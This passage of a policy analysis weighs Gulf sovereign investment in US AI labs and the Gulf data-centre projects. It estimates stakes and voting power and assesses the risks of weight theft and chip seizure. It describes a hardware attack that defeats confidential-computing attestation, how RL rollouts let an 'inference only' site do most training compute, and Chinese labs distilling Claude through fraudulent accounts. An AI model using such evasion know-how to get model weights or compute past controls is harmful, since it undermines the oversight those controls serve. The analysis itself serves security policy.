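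If the UAE enforces its own rules against passing technology to China, American inspectors have less to do, and a shared list of sensitive technologies would make cheating easier to define. This is the best argument that supporters of the Gulf ties can draw from the declaration. The declaration could even help the screen-and-license camp, which needs foreign governments to supply information that American officials cannot collect themselves.

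But the declaration does little about the particular ties in dispute. Saudi Arabia did not sign it, although HUMAIN owns SpaceX shares and xAI plans to train secret models there. The signatories were mainly concerned with hostile outsiders, whereas the argument for state control is largely about what a friendly host or shareholder might do. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, notes that the text does not name China or specify how the governments will carry out their commitments. Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused.

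The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and hoped that private investors and sovereign funds would add more. Washington was therefore inviting into its own programme the same kind of state investor that critics want to keep out of the labs. The funding is uncertain, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the American share Congress had approved or the department had spent.

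*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint shows that Beijing dislikes the group, but it is poor evidence that the group has changed what any Gulf state buys.

### Would the Gulf states turn to China?

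Supporters of the deals often say the Gulf states will build with China if America refuses them. Aschenbrenner's plan to share older models was partly an answer to this argument, but he also thought the labs had created much of the problem. In his interview with Patel, he said Gulf rulers had a role in AGI only because American companies were "getting them excited and offering it to them".

Aschenbrenner also doubted that the UAE could turn its money into progress. Patel replied that this was hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's own account of AI. If building AGI is close to an industrial process, in which more computing power and better algorithms reliably produce a better model, a rich state should be able to catch up by buying the inputs. Aschenbrenner answered that the important thing would be stealing the algorithms and weights. His confidence that the UAE could not compete alone therefore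 depends on the labs keeping their secrets, which he said in the same interview were extremely easy to steal.

The threat to turn to China also depends on what chips China can sell. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, some years behind the best, but that nobody knew how many they could produce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The American plan for G42 alone would have supplied the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. Lawfare wrote that only the United States could provide high-end chips at scale at the time.

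Less direct evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia, which broke in November, brought new uncertainty to the Middle East's technology plans. If Gulf builders could easily have switched to Huawei, trouble at an American supplier would have worried them less. The UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration the same week, which seems unlikely if they were preparing to turn to China instead.

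Chinese chips could become a practical option sooner in the Gulf than elsewhere. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity, and the Gulf has plenty. Running a finished model also needs less capable chips than training a frontier one, so Chinese hardware could take over some inference first.

China also offers the Gulf states more than chips. In September 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on American chips. Huawei was already running cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia. Gulf funds can buy Nvidia chips while also investing in Chinese AI companies, and what happened to G42's ByteDance shares shows how hard it can be to tell whether they have stopped investing in those companies. The Gulf states do not have to choose a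 side, and Fast Company doubted that any quantity of American chips could persuade them to.

The Gulf's threat to turn elsewhere was weak for large numbers of advanced chips, which mattered most to the labs, and stronger for models, cloud services and investment. This supports the case for screening and licensing more than the administration's position. If the Gulf could not get the chips elsewhere, Washington could have asked for strict terms without losing the customer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in 2025 that America's bargaining power was probably greater than it would be for years to come.

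The administration replies that America should tie in customers before China can supply them. This is a reasonable bet if Chinese production will grow soon and Gulf customers would then find it costly to switch. But it also means that supporters of the deals cannot both describe China as an immediate alternative when they warn against strict terms and as too far behind to matter when they reassure people about stolen technology.

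### The questions in dispute

The three positions rest on different answers to the following questions of fact.

1. **Can a foreign shareholder or large customer change what a lab does?** If passive stakes give no influence, most of the case against Gulf money falls away, and only the data centres remain.
2. **Could a host government copy a model or seize enough chips to matter?** The case for state control needs this to be likely, and to happen faster than Washington could respond.
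3. **Can investment review find a harmful stake and remove it?** The argument from proportion fails if funds can keep their influence through a related company or a side agreement.
4. **Do licence conditions still bind once the chips are in the Gulf?** The answer depends on inspections, on remote access and on whether the buyer will need another licence soon.
5. **How long would it take to replace Gulf money and electricity?** A delay of a few months would make refusing the deals cheap. A delay of several years might cost America more than the deals put at risk.
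6. **How soon could China supply the Gulf with advanced chips in large numbers?** The sooner it can, the stronger the case for signing customers up now and the weaker Washington's hand in setting terms.
7. **Is the US government less tied to Gulf funders than the labs are?** Advocates of state control need the answer to be yes.

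## Whether foreign investors and customers gain influence over a lab

The size of a funding round is a poor guide to how much any one investor owns. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was among the leaders of Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Earlier that month, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described talks in which MGX would invest hundreds of millions of dollars. If MGX paid a sum in that range, it supplied about 3% of the round at most.

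### Who holds what

An investor that leads a round negotiates the price and terms on which everyone else invests, often in return for a bigger allocation. Leading a round does not by itself give the investor lasting power over the company. EnterpriseAM names four co-leads besides MGX, including the American firms Founders Fund and Dragoneer. The table lists the size of each round separately from the Gulf fund's part in it.

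| Fund | Lab | Date | Whole round | The fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIA | Anthropic | 2025 | $13 billion | Participant |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Co-lead, after talks about "hundreds of millions" |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Participant |
| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026 (stock market listing) | About $94 billion | Bought more shares |
| MGX | OpenAI | 2026 | $122 billion | Co-lead, in its fifth follow-on investment |
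| MGX | xAI | By February 2026 | $20 billion | Participant |

QIA and HUMAIN also invested in xAI, according to Semafor. SpaceX absorbed the lab on 2 February 2026, forming a combined business worth $1.25 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. QIA's stake, like HUMAIN's, presumably became SpaceX shares.

It is unclear when Abu Dhabi first bought into Anthropic. EnterpriseAM calls Qatar's QIA the lab's only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, while Varghese writes that Abu Dhabi's MGX held shares by then.

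Other foreign states own shares as well. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, is among Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports that GIC also helped to lead the $65 billion round. A rule against all state-owned shareholders would therefore apply to a close partner of the United States as well as to the Gulf monarchies.

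It is harder to find out what percentage of a lab an investor owns than which funding rounds the investor joined. US securities rules require a listed company to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, but smaller holders can usually go unnamed. While OpenAI remains private, it does not have to name even the holders above 5%. In a newsletter post, *AI*, Parekh (2026) expects the company to list in 2027.

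### From a cheque to a share of the votes

Bloomberg reported a range for MGX's investment in Anthropic's February round, which valued the company at $380 billion. If MGX put in $500 million, an assumed figure from the middle of that range, it bought about 0.13% of Anthropic. Crediting MGX with the whole $30 billion round would put its stake at 7.9%, which is sixty times too much.

MGX's total stake is larger than that. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News its Anthropic shares had a paper gain of about $20 billion at $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading. A $500 million purchase in February could not have produced that gain, because Anthropic's valuation rose only about fourfold between then and the listing. MGX must have invested much more, or much earlier.

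The gain gives a rough estimate of MGX's stake. It equals the value of the shares minus what MGX paid for them, so the number of shares is the gain plus that cost, divided by the share price. The cost is unknown, but MGX would own about 206 million shares if it had paid nothing, and more if it paid anything.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. MGX therefore owns at least about 1.5%. If it paid $5 billion, which is also an assumption, its stake would be about 1.9%.

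Votes at Anthropic do not follow ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, describes five classes of stock:

- **Class A** is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- **Class N** has the same economic rights but no vote. Its holders are mainly business partners, and Amazon's and Google's shares are all of this kind.
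- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board.
- **Class E** goes to employees and has votes on a few matters only.

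If all of MGX's shares are Class A, it has roughly 1.1% of the total vote. Excluding Amazon's and Google's 3.7 billion shares, at most 9.6 billion shares carry a vote, and MGX's 206 million are about 2.1% of those. Class A holders share the 49.9% of votes that the founders do not have, so MGX's portion of the total vote is about half that. The figure would be slightly higher if other partners hold many non-voting shares, and zero if MGX's own shares are Class N.

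That 1.1% carries less influence than it appears to. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on the remaining seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. A critic may object to so few people holding so much power, but this arrangement does not give Abu Dhabi control.

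Voting power is even more concentrated at SpaceX. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended listing document, describes a class of stock with ten votes per share and the right to elect most of the board. Elon Musk had 85.1% of the votes shortly before the company listed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If HUMAIN's holding was worth $3 billion at the time of the merger, it would have been 0.24% of the combined company and an even smaller share of the votes.

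A restructuring in October 2025 gave OpenAI's non-profit foundation the right to appoint the company's board. MGX has invested in OpenAI more often than in either rival, but its shares give it no say in who the directors are.

### Influence without votes

An investor can also have the right to appoint a director, who helps choose the chief executive and approve large contracts, or a board observer, who has no vote but hears the discussion and usually reads the same papers as the directors. Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts, and sometimes to budgets and plans. American investment reviewers consider these rights as well as the size of the stake.

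Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's filing. They include an investors' rights agreement and separate financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Rijo mentions no separate contract with MGX or QIA. This is moderately good evidence that neither fund negotiated an important special right, because a company must normally file its material contracts. However, the investors' rights agreement could contain such rights, and a company need not file a side letter it considers immaterial.

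MGX has invested in three competing labs, which makes information rights more sensitive than usual. A fund that learned one lab's plans might pass them to another or invest with better knowledge than anyone else. In October 2026 MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Varghese. The board could have learned this from the press or from private accounts. Because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, whatever the fund learns could reach the Emirati state quickly. But revenue figures are far less sensitive than model weights, which an ordinary investor has no reason to receive.

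Contracts can give a company much more leverage than shares do. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes, yet Lichtenberg's account suggests that they could hurt it badly. They supply many of its chips, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them over the next decade whether or not it uses what it buys. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud providers, including these two. According to the filing, the providers may favour their own computing needs and learn things that help their rival models. Rijo adds that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that the interest on Broadcom's notes rises from 9% to 13% during a breach.

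These accounts don't show MGX having anything comparable at Anthropic. Its leverage at OpenAI may be greater, because it shares a chairman with G42, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE. A dispute in one relationship could affect the other, and a count of votes would not reflect that.

The last route to influence is the next funding round. A lab that expects to need more money has a reason to keep an existing investor happy, even one with no formal rights. That reason is weaker if other investors would provide the money instead. MoneyWeek names four leads and six co-leads in Anthropic's $65 billion round, and MGX is not one of them, so Anthropic could probably have replaced any money from MGX without much trouble.

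By late 2026 Anthropic needed any single investor even less. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for nearly $94 billion (Anthropic 2026), and raised another $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. But Mowshowitz puts the lab's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If its revenue fell short of expectations, Anthropic could seek large investors again.

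MGX also depends on Anthropic. It raised $49 billion for its first fund, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that it wants to manage more than $100 billion. A $20 billion gain on one company is a large part of its success so far. MGX would lose money if it damaged Anthropic or dumped its shares to make a point, though a state may sometimes accept a loss that a private fund would not.

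### Anthropic's change of course

The clearest statement of how a passive investor might gain influence comes from the head of a lab that later took the money.

Anthropic first had to decide whether to accept Gulf investment in early 2024, when the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8% in the lab. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money, citing national security. Most of the shares went to ATIC Third International Investment, an Emirati company that belonged to Mubadala, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* (2025). Semafor describes the refusal as covering the whole region, but by WIRED's account it applied to Saudi Arabia, and Abu Dhabi was already an investor. The purchase may also explain MGX's large gain two years later, if Mubadala passed the shares on to MGX, but that is a guess.

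In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. In the internal message, which WIRED obtained, he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He was not happy about enriching authoritarian rulers, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

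He said Anthropic would accept a narrow, purely financial investment but would continue to oppose large training sites in the Gulf. Much like Aschenbrenner, he argued that such sites could give an authoritarian host military power and leverage.

Amodei also wrote that investors who might join future rounds would have some soft power, which could make their later requests harder to refuse. He worried that the largest sums might require concessions. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more. He expected accusations of hypocrisy.

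Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told WIRED that the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil, and that the company believed in sharing the benefits of AI and served the Middle East commercially. This explains why Anthropic would sell to the region without building there, but it gives little reason for the region's rulers to be shareholders.

QIA joined the $13 billion round later in 2025, and MGX bought shares three times in 2026.

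Biddle (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, a June 2026 article for The Intercept. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Biddle pointed out that the paper condemned the Chinese government's use of AI for repression but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of the company. He concluded that Anthropic was as calculating and ethically flexible as its competitors.

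Biddle is right that the paper's language fits badly with Anthropic's list of shareholders. Readers judging the paper's arguments about authoritarian states would have wanted to know that one such state stood to profit from the company. Anthropic could reply that the paper was about who leads in developing AI, and that a small shareholding does not give Abu Dhabi that lead. This reply addresses the inconsistency better than it addresses the paper's failure to mention the shareholding.

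The memo partly supports the character version of the argument. Amodei knew about a risk and accepted it for the money. He also predicted that the pressure would grow, so Anthropic cannot claim that nobody foresaw it. It is harder to show that he had a real alternative. In its November 2026 listing, Anthropic sold stock worth about as much as he thought the Gulf could offer in total, and most of the buyers did not need to be Gulf states. But in mid-2025 the company was far smaller and could not have counted on raising that much. OpenAI and xAI were already taking Gulf money, and a lab that refused it could have fallen behind them.

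Amodei himself described this as a race to the bottom that would continue unless some authority stopped it. Aschenbrenner described the same tragedy of the commons in security, and both cases support a rule for every lab more than a change of control.

Breaking the limits they set themselves would count more heavily against Anthropic's leaders. Amodei promised to refuse requests for anything beyond a financial return, and Biddle's article says the 2026 policy paper fully embraces keeping data centres at home. If Anthropic began training models in Abu Dhabi after taking MGX's money, the soft power that Amodei warned about would be a good explanation.

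### Foreign customers

Customers can pressure a lab by threatening to leave, but when a lab has millions of customers, losing any one of them usually matters little. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. That figure measures use rather than revenue, and many consumers pay nothing while large companies pay a lot. Still, it suggests that foreign demand is broad, and broad demand gives no single government much influence over a lab.

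A government contract is different because one buyer speaks for a whole country. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme under which it would help governments to build data centres and give their citizens customised versions of ChatGPT. It described the aim as building "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the US". Partner countries would also invest in OpenAI's wider Stargate data centre project, so the programme deliberately turned customers into funders. (The old "countries plan" had governments bidding against each other, whereas this one needs Washington's cooperation.)

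The UAE, the first partner, is now a customer, a host and, through MGX, a shareholder. Its purchases alone would give it little influence. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, so a contract worth an assumed $100 million a year would bring in 0.2% of that. Hosting gives the UAE more to bargain with than its spending on ChatGPT does.

A government that buys a national version of a model may also ask for changes to it. Some would be harmless, such as better handling of a local dialect, but others could make the model's answers comply with the country's censorship laws. OpenAI might agree to the censorship changes for one country without altering the model it sells elsewhere. That would be a real concession to a foreign government, but it would not give that government control over the company's main decisions.

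In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer its products. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This counts against the character version of the argument, since executives who always put money first would not have adopted the rule.

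Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law could force Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were, to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. In principle, the same reasoning applies to a Gulf state fund, because the state that owns it can give it orders. But a Chinese-owned customer uses the model every day and can study its answers, while a small shareholder receives dividends, if there are any, and perhaps some financial accounts.

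In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent customer accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were using distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Distillation doesn't copy the weights, and the imitator usually lacks some of the original's abilities, but it can save a rival a lot of expensive research.

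Anthropic's ban on serving China did not stop the accounts because they were disguised. None of this required an investment or a data centre abroad, and a state-run lab that sold its models to the public would face the same problem. The state-run lab could avoid the problem by selling to fewer people, but Anthropic can do that too, as it does when it limits a model to approved organisations.

Washington can also decide who may use the strongest models. It issued a temporary order against Anthropic's Fable model within days of the model's release, according to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). The order stopped sales, which no foreign customer had the power to do. Anthropic warns in its listing document that future orders or laws could bar it from serving customers linked to China or limit where it deploys its models (Zhou, *The China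 Clause*, 2026).

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a regulation that would have created a permanent licence requirement for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the regulation. The requirement applied to copies of the weights, so foreign customers could still have sent questions to a model running in the United States.

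### Looking for a case of influence

Semafor and Varghese describe MGX's holdings in some detail but report no case in which the fund asked a lab for something and got it. Their articles focus on what investors bought and how much they made, so they would probably have missed any private request.

Large concessions would be hard to hide. If a fund persuaded a lab to delay a model, move a training run abroad or admit a new director, employees and rival investors would notice, and a listed company might have to disclose it. No such case is known after several years of Gulf investment, which makes it less likely that the funds direct any lab's main decisions.

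A lab might, however, make small concessions, such as dropping a critical sentence about the UAE from a report or deciding not to publish research on how Gulf police use AI. Nobody at the fund would need to ask, because the staff would already know who the shareholders were. Soft power of this kind could explain Anthropic's silence about Abu Dhabi in its 2026 policy paper, but the company might also have been concerned about China and given Abu Dhabi no thought. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from the paper alone.

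A foreign state may obtain a company's secrets without owning shares in it. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing users' private data to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, and the other had left the country. A Saudi prince was among Twitter's largest shareholders at the time, but prosecutors argued that Saudi officials had recruited insiders. A state that wants model weights could recruit insiders at a lab whether or not it had invested there, and selling any shares it held would not stop it.

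Influence through money would most likely appear first at OpenAI. Its spending commitments are enormous, and it still has to raise money from investors it knows, including MGX, which co-led its latest round. Anthropic, by contrast, can now raise money from the public on the Nasdaq, where its shareholders can also sell their shares.

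## Whether building data centres in the Gulf puts models and computing power at risk

A Gulf fund can own shares in a lab without having access to its models, but a data centre in the Gulf puts the lab's machines, and sometimes its models, in a country whose government controls the police and the power supply. The risk depends partly on what runs there. In December 2026, most of the Gulf's planned AI capacity did not yet exist.

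### What exists and who controls it

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments unveiled it in May 2025 as a five-gigawatt site, with G42 leading a group of American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that at full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

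Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, is the first part of the campus. The partners originally said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, would operate it. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images and company documents, thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well, which would mean that OpenAI rents them from G42.

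Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no running capacity at the site on 18 November 2026. Three weeks later, the first two buildings, meant for 200 megawatts, were complete, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). They cannot provide computing power without working chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings could hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the 35,000 newer chips that the US government authorised for G42 in November 2025 would fill about a third of that capacity. Epoch AI expects the site to reach a full gigawatt around January 2028.

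In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. It has far less today. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, reports that HUMAIN has deployed its first 18,000 advanced chips. These equal about 45,000 H100s and would draw roughly 35 megawatts. In October 2026, HUMAIN and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, according to Hancock. HUMAIN runs its own sites and sells the computing power to customers.

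The xAI project is a separate plan for at least 500 megawatts. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes it as a framework agreement, which normally leaves the detailed contracts for later. According to RCR Wireless' *Elon Musk's xAI eyes data center expansion in Saudi Arabia*, xAI had earlier discussed leasing space in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN will therefore probably own the building, but it is less clear who will own and operate the chips.

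| Site | Building | Chips | Main user | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42's; OpenAI and Oracle to operate | OpenAI | None in mid-November 2026 | 1 GW |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 and partners | Not settled | Not settled | None | 4 GW |
| HUMAIN's sites | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Paying customers | About 35 MW of advanced chips | 6 GW by 2034 |
| xAI project | Probably HUMAIN | Unclear | xAI | None reported | 0.5 GW |

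Dubach points out that the US government, which Aschenbrenner expected to take over the labs, authorised the Gulf sites he had warned about. Advocates of state control therefore have to explain why officials would be more cautious about such sites once they ran the labs.

### Copying a model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, so a thief inside the building would not have to send anything over the network.

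Labs can encrypt the weights on disk and while they travel between machines. But the weights must be decrypted when the model runs, because chips cannot do arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. Newer processors partly solve this with confidential computing. The chip first produces a signed message to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The lab then sends it the key, and the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. This prevents a technician who pulls out a disk or an administrator who logs in without permission from reading the weights.

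Confidential computing offers less protection against someone who can open the machines. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University fitted a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys used to sign the messages that vouch for a machine's security. Someone with such a key can make a compromised machine appear secure. Chip makers generally do not promise to prevent such tampering. A lab has to assume that a government with skilled engineers and months of undisturbed access could do the same.

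An American operator is supposed to prevent that undisturbed access. If Oracle's staff control the doors and notice when a server goes missing, G42 cannot quietly take one apart. But the host government issues the staff's visas, can order a search under its own laws, and could recruit one of them. So an American operator makes secret copying harder, but it can't stop a government willing to use force openly. A lab that saw a break-in could refuse to send its next model, though it could not get back the one already taken.

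Building data centres in the Gulf adds to a risk that already exists in the United States. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every American frontier lab, and a spy in California could steal the same models as a spy in the Gulf. Gulf sites mean more buildings to guard, in countries where the local government may itself try to steal the models.

The danger also depends on which models run there. The OpenAI models already running in Saudi Arabia are open, so anyone can download them. American labs have committed to getting most of their training compute through 2027 from suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank. Many of the largest training runs are therefore unlikely to move to the Gulf soon. The main exception is xAI's plan to train secret models in Saudi Arabia.

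Stargate UAE could become another exception even if nobody trains a model there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Serving those models from Abu Dhabi would require storing their weights there. OpenAI could keep its best model in the United States and run older ones locally, but Emirati customers might then complain that they were not getting what Ellison described.

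A stolen copy of a model loses value as better models come out. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note that a version running in a local data centre falls behind without the provider's updates. This is somewhat reassuring if the worry is commercial competition, but much less so if the model can find ways into foreign computer networks, because a thief might need only a few weeks to do serious damage with it.

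### Why "inference only" is a weak assurance

One possible compromise is to let Gulf sites run finished models but not train new ones. This would keep training code and unfinished models in the United States, but it would not protect the weights of finished models, which would still be on site.

The line between running and training is also hard to draw. After a model has learned from text, labs improve it through reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

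1. The lab copies the current model to many machines.
2. Each machine attempts problems in mathematics, programming or other subjects, often trying the same problem dozens of times.
3. A program marks the attempts.
4. Other machines adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.
5. The lab sends the new weights to the first group of machines and repeats the process.

A lab could run inference, the second step, in Abu Dhabi and do the fourth step in Texas. It could then truthfully say that its Gulf site only ran models.

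As a rule of thumb, producing a fragment of text takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and learning from it takes about six. But chips run less efficiently when producing text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If they are a quarter as efficient (an assumed figure), producing the attempts takes eight units of chip time for every six spent learning, or 57% of the total. If the lab discards half the attempts before the learning step, the share rises to 73%. A site that officially does no training could then do most of the computing for this stage of training.

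Inspectors could still catch some violations. Training a model on text needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and the fast network connecting them is hard to hide. When a model is trained by practising tasks, its attempts need far fewer chips working together, so from outside they look like customer traffic.

A rule about which weights may enter the country would avoid this problem. The US government could allow only open models, for example, or models a generation behind the best, as Aschenbrenner suggested for the UAE. Auditors could check compliance from the lab's records in the United States, without working out what each chip in Abu Dhabi was doing.

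### G42's links with China

Aschenbrenner feared that a stolen model would end up in China, and American officials once had good reason to share that fear because of G42's Chinese shareholdings and Huawei chips. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42.

G42 agreed to give up both, which opened the way to Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal in April 2024. A year later, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

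The break was only partial, because G42's ByteDance shares stayed under Sheikh Tahnoon's control in Lunate, a state-owned investment vehicle. Powers writes that the UAE also continued to work with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. Emirati officials therefore still have Chinese partners who would value a stolen model, and G42's promises do not bind the rest of the state.

None of this shows that American technology has passed through G42 to China since the break. Powers criticises the Gulf deals but cites no such case. That is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence leak or a prosecution would be more likely to reveal a secret transfer than an essay on economics would. The clearest later link ran in the other direction, when G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university built K2 Think on a Chinese open model.

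### What a host would gain by seizing the chips

Suppose a host seizes a share *s* of all the world's AI compute. Everyone else keeps 1 − *s*, so their advantage over the host is (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. When *s* is 25%, the result is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, which is the three-to-one ratio that worried Aschenbrenner. (He treated everyone else as America, though some of that compute is Chinese.)

The Gulf's real share is much smaller. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, puts worldwide chip sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. In a later Epoch AI report, summarised by Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 12 million H100s make up 27% of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. The 12 million seems to include sites still under construction. The lower total is safer here because it makes the Gulf's share look larger.

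Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced sites totalling 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and projects about 370 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2031. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a much more cautious estimate of over 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The last row of the table combines that lower figure with the whole Abu Dhabi campus and HUMAIN's target for 2034, so it is close to a worst case.

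| Case | Gulf compute | World compute | Share | Ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's example | – | – | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| HUMAIN's first advanced chips | 45,000 H100s | 20.2 million | 0.2% | About 450 to 1 |
| The same, plus 200 MW in Abu Dhabi once full | 298,000 H100s | 20.2 million | 1.5% | About 67 to 1 |
| Announced sites, 2031 | 8.5 GW | 370 GW | 2.3% | About 43 to 1 |
| Largest plans, slow growth elsewhere | 11 GW | 100 GW | 11% | About 8 to 1 |

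The figures for operating clusters leave out smaller ones, such as those that American cloud companies run in the region, but even doubling the Gulf's share would not bring it near 25%. To host a quarter of 370 gigawatts, the Gulf would need more than 90 gigawatts of data centres, which would use about 800 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly. That is roughly as much electricity as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Gulf states generated in 2023.

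These ratios can also understate how much a seizure would matter. A finished Stargate UAE would hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. The largest AI data centre in late 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. A host with 1% or 2% of the world's compute could therefore have enough chips in one place to train a very capable model, if it also had the researchers and methods.

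If G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, it could break its contract with OpenAI and use them itself, so the host might not need to seize anything. The chips would keep working without Nvidia's permission, and G42 could load an open model onto them the same day. Losing American support would do it very little harm at first.

The losses would grow with time. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and G42 would run out of replacements. It would also get no software fixes or newer hardware. Europe 2031 estimates that world compute is currently multiplying by about 2.2 each year. At that rate, a host that held 1.5% of it and could buy no more chips would hold 0.7% after one year and 0.3% after two.

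Seizing data centres is therefore a poor way to build a lasting AI industry, and a host country would do it only if it expected a large gain within a year or two. Without the weights of a frontier model, it would have a large data centre but only the open models available to everyone. The worst case is that it has also copied a frontier model, because it could then immediately use all its chips to run that model and do research to improve it.

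### The threat to cut power or access

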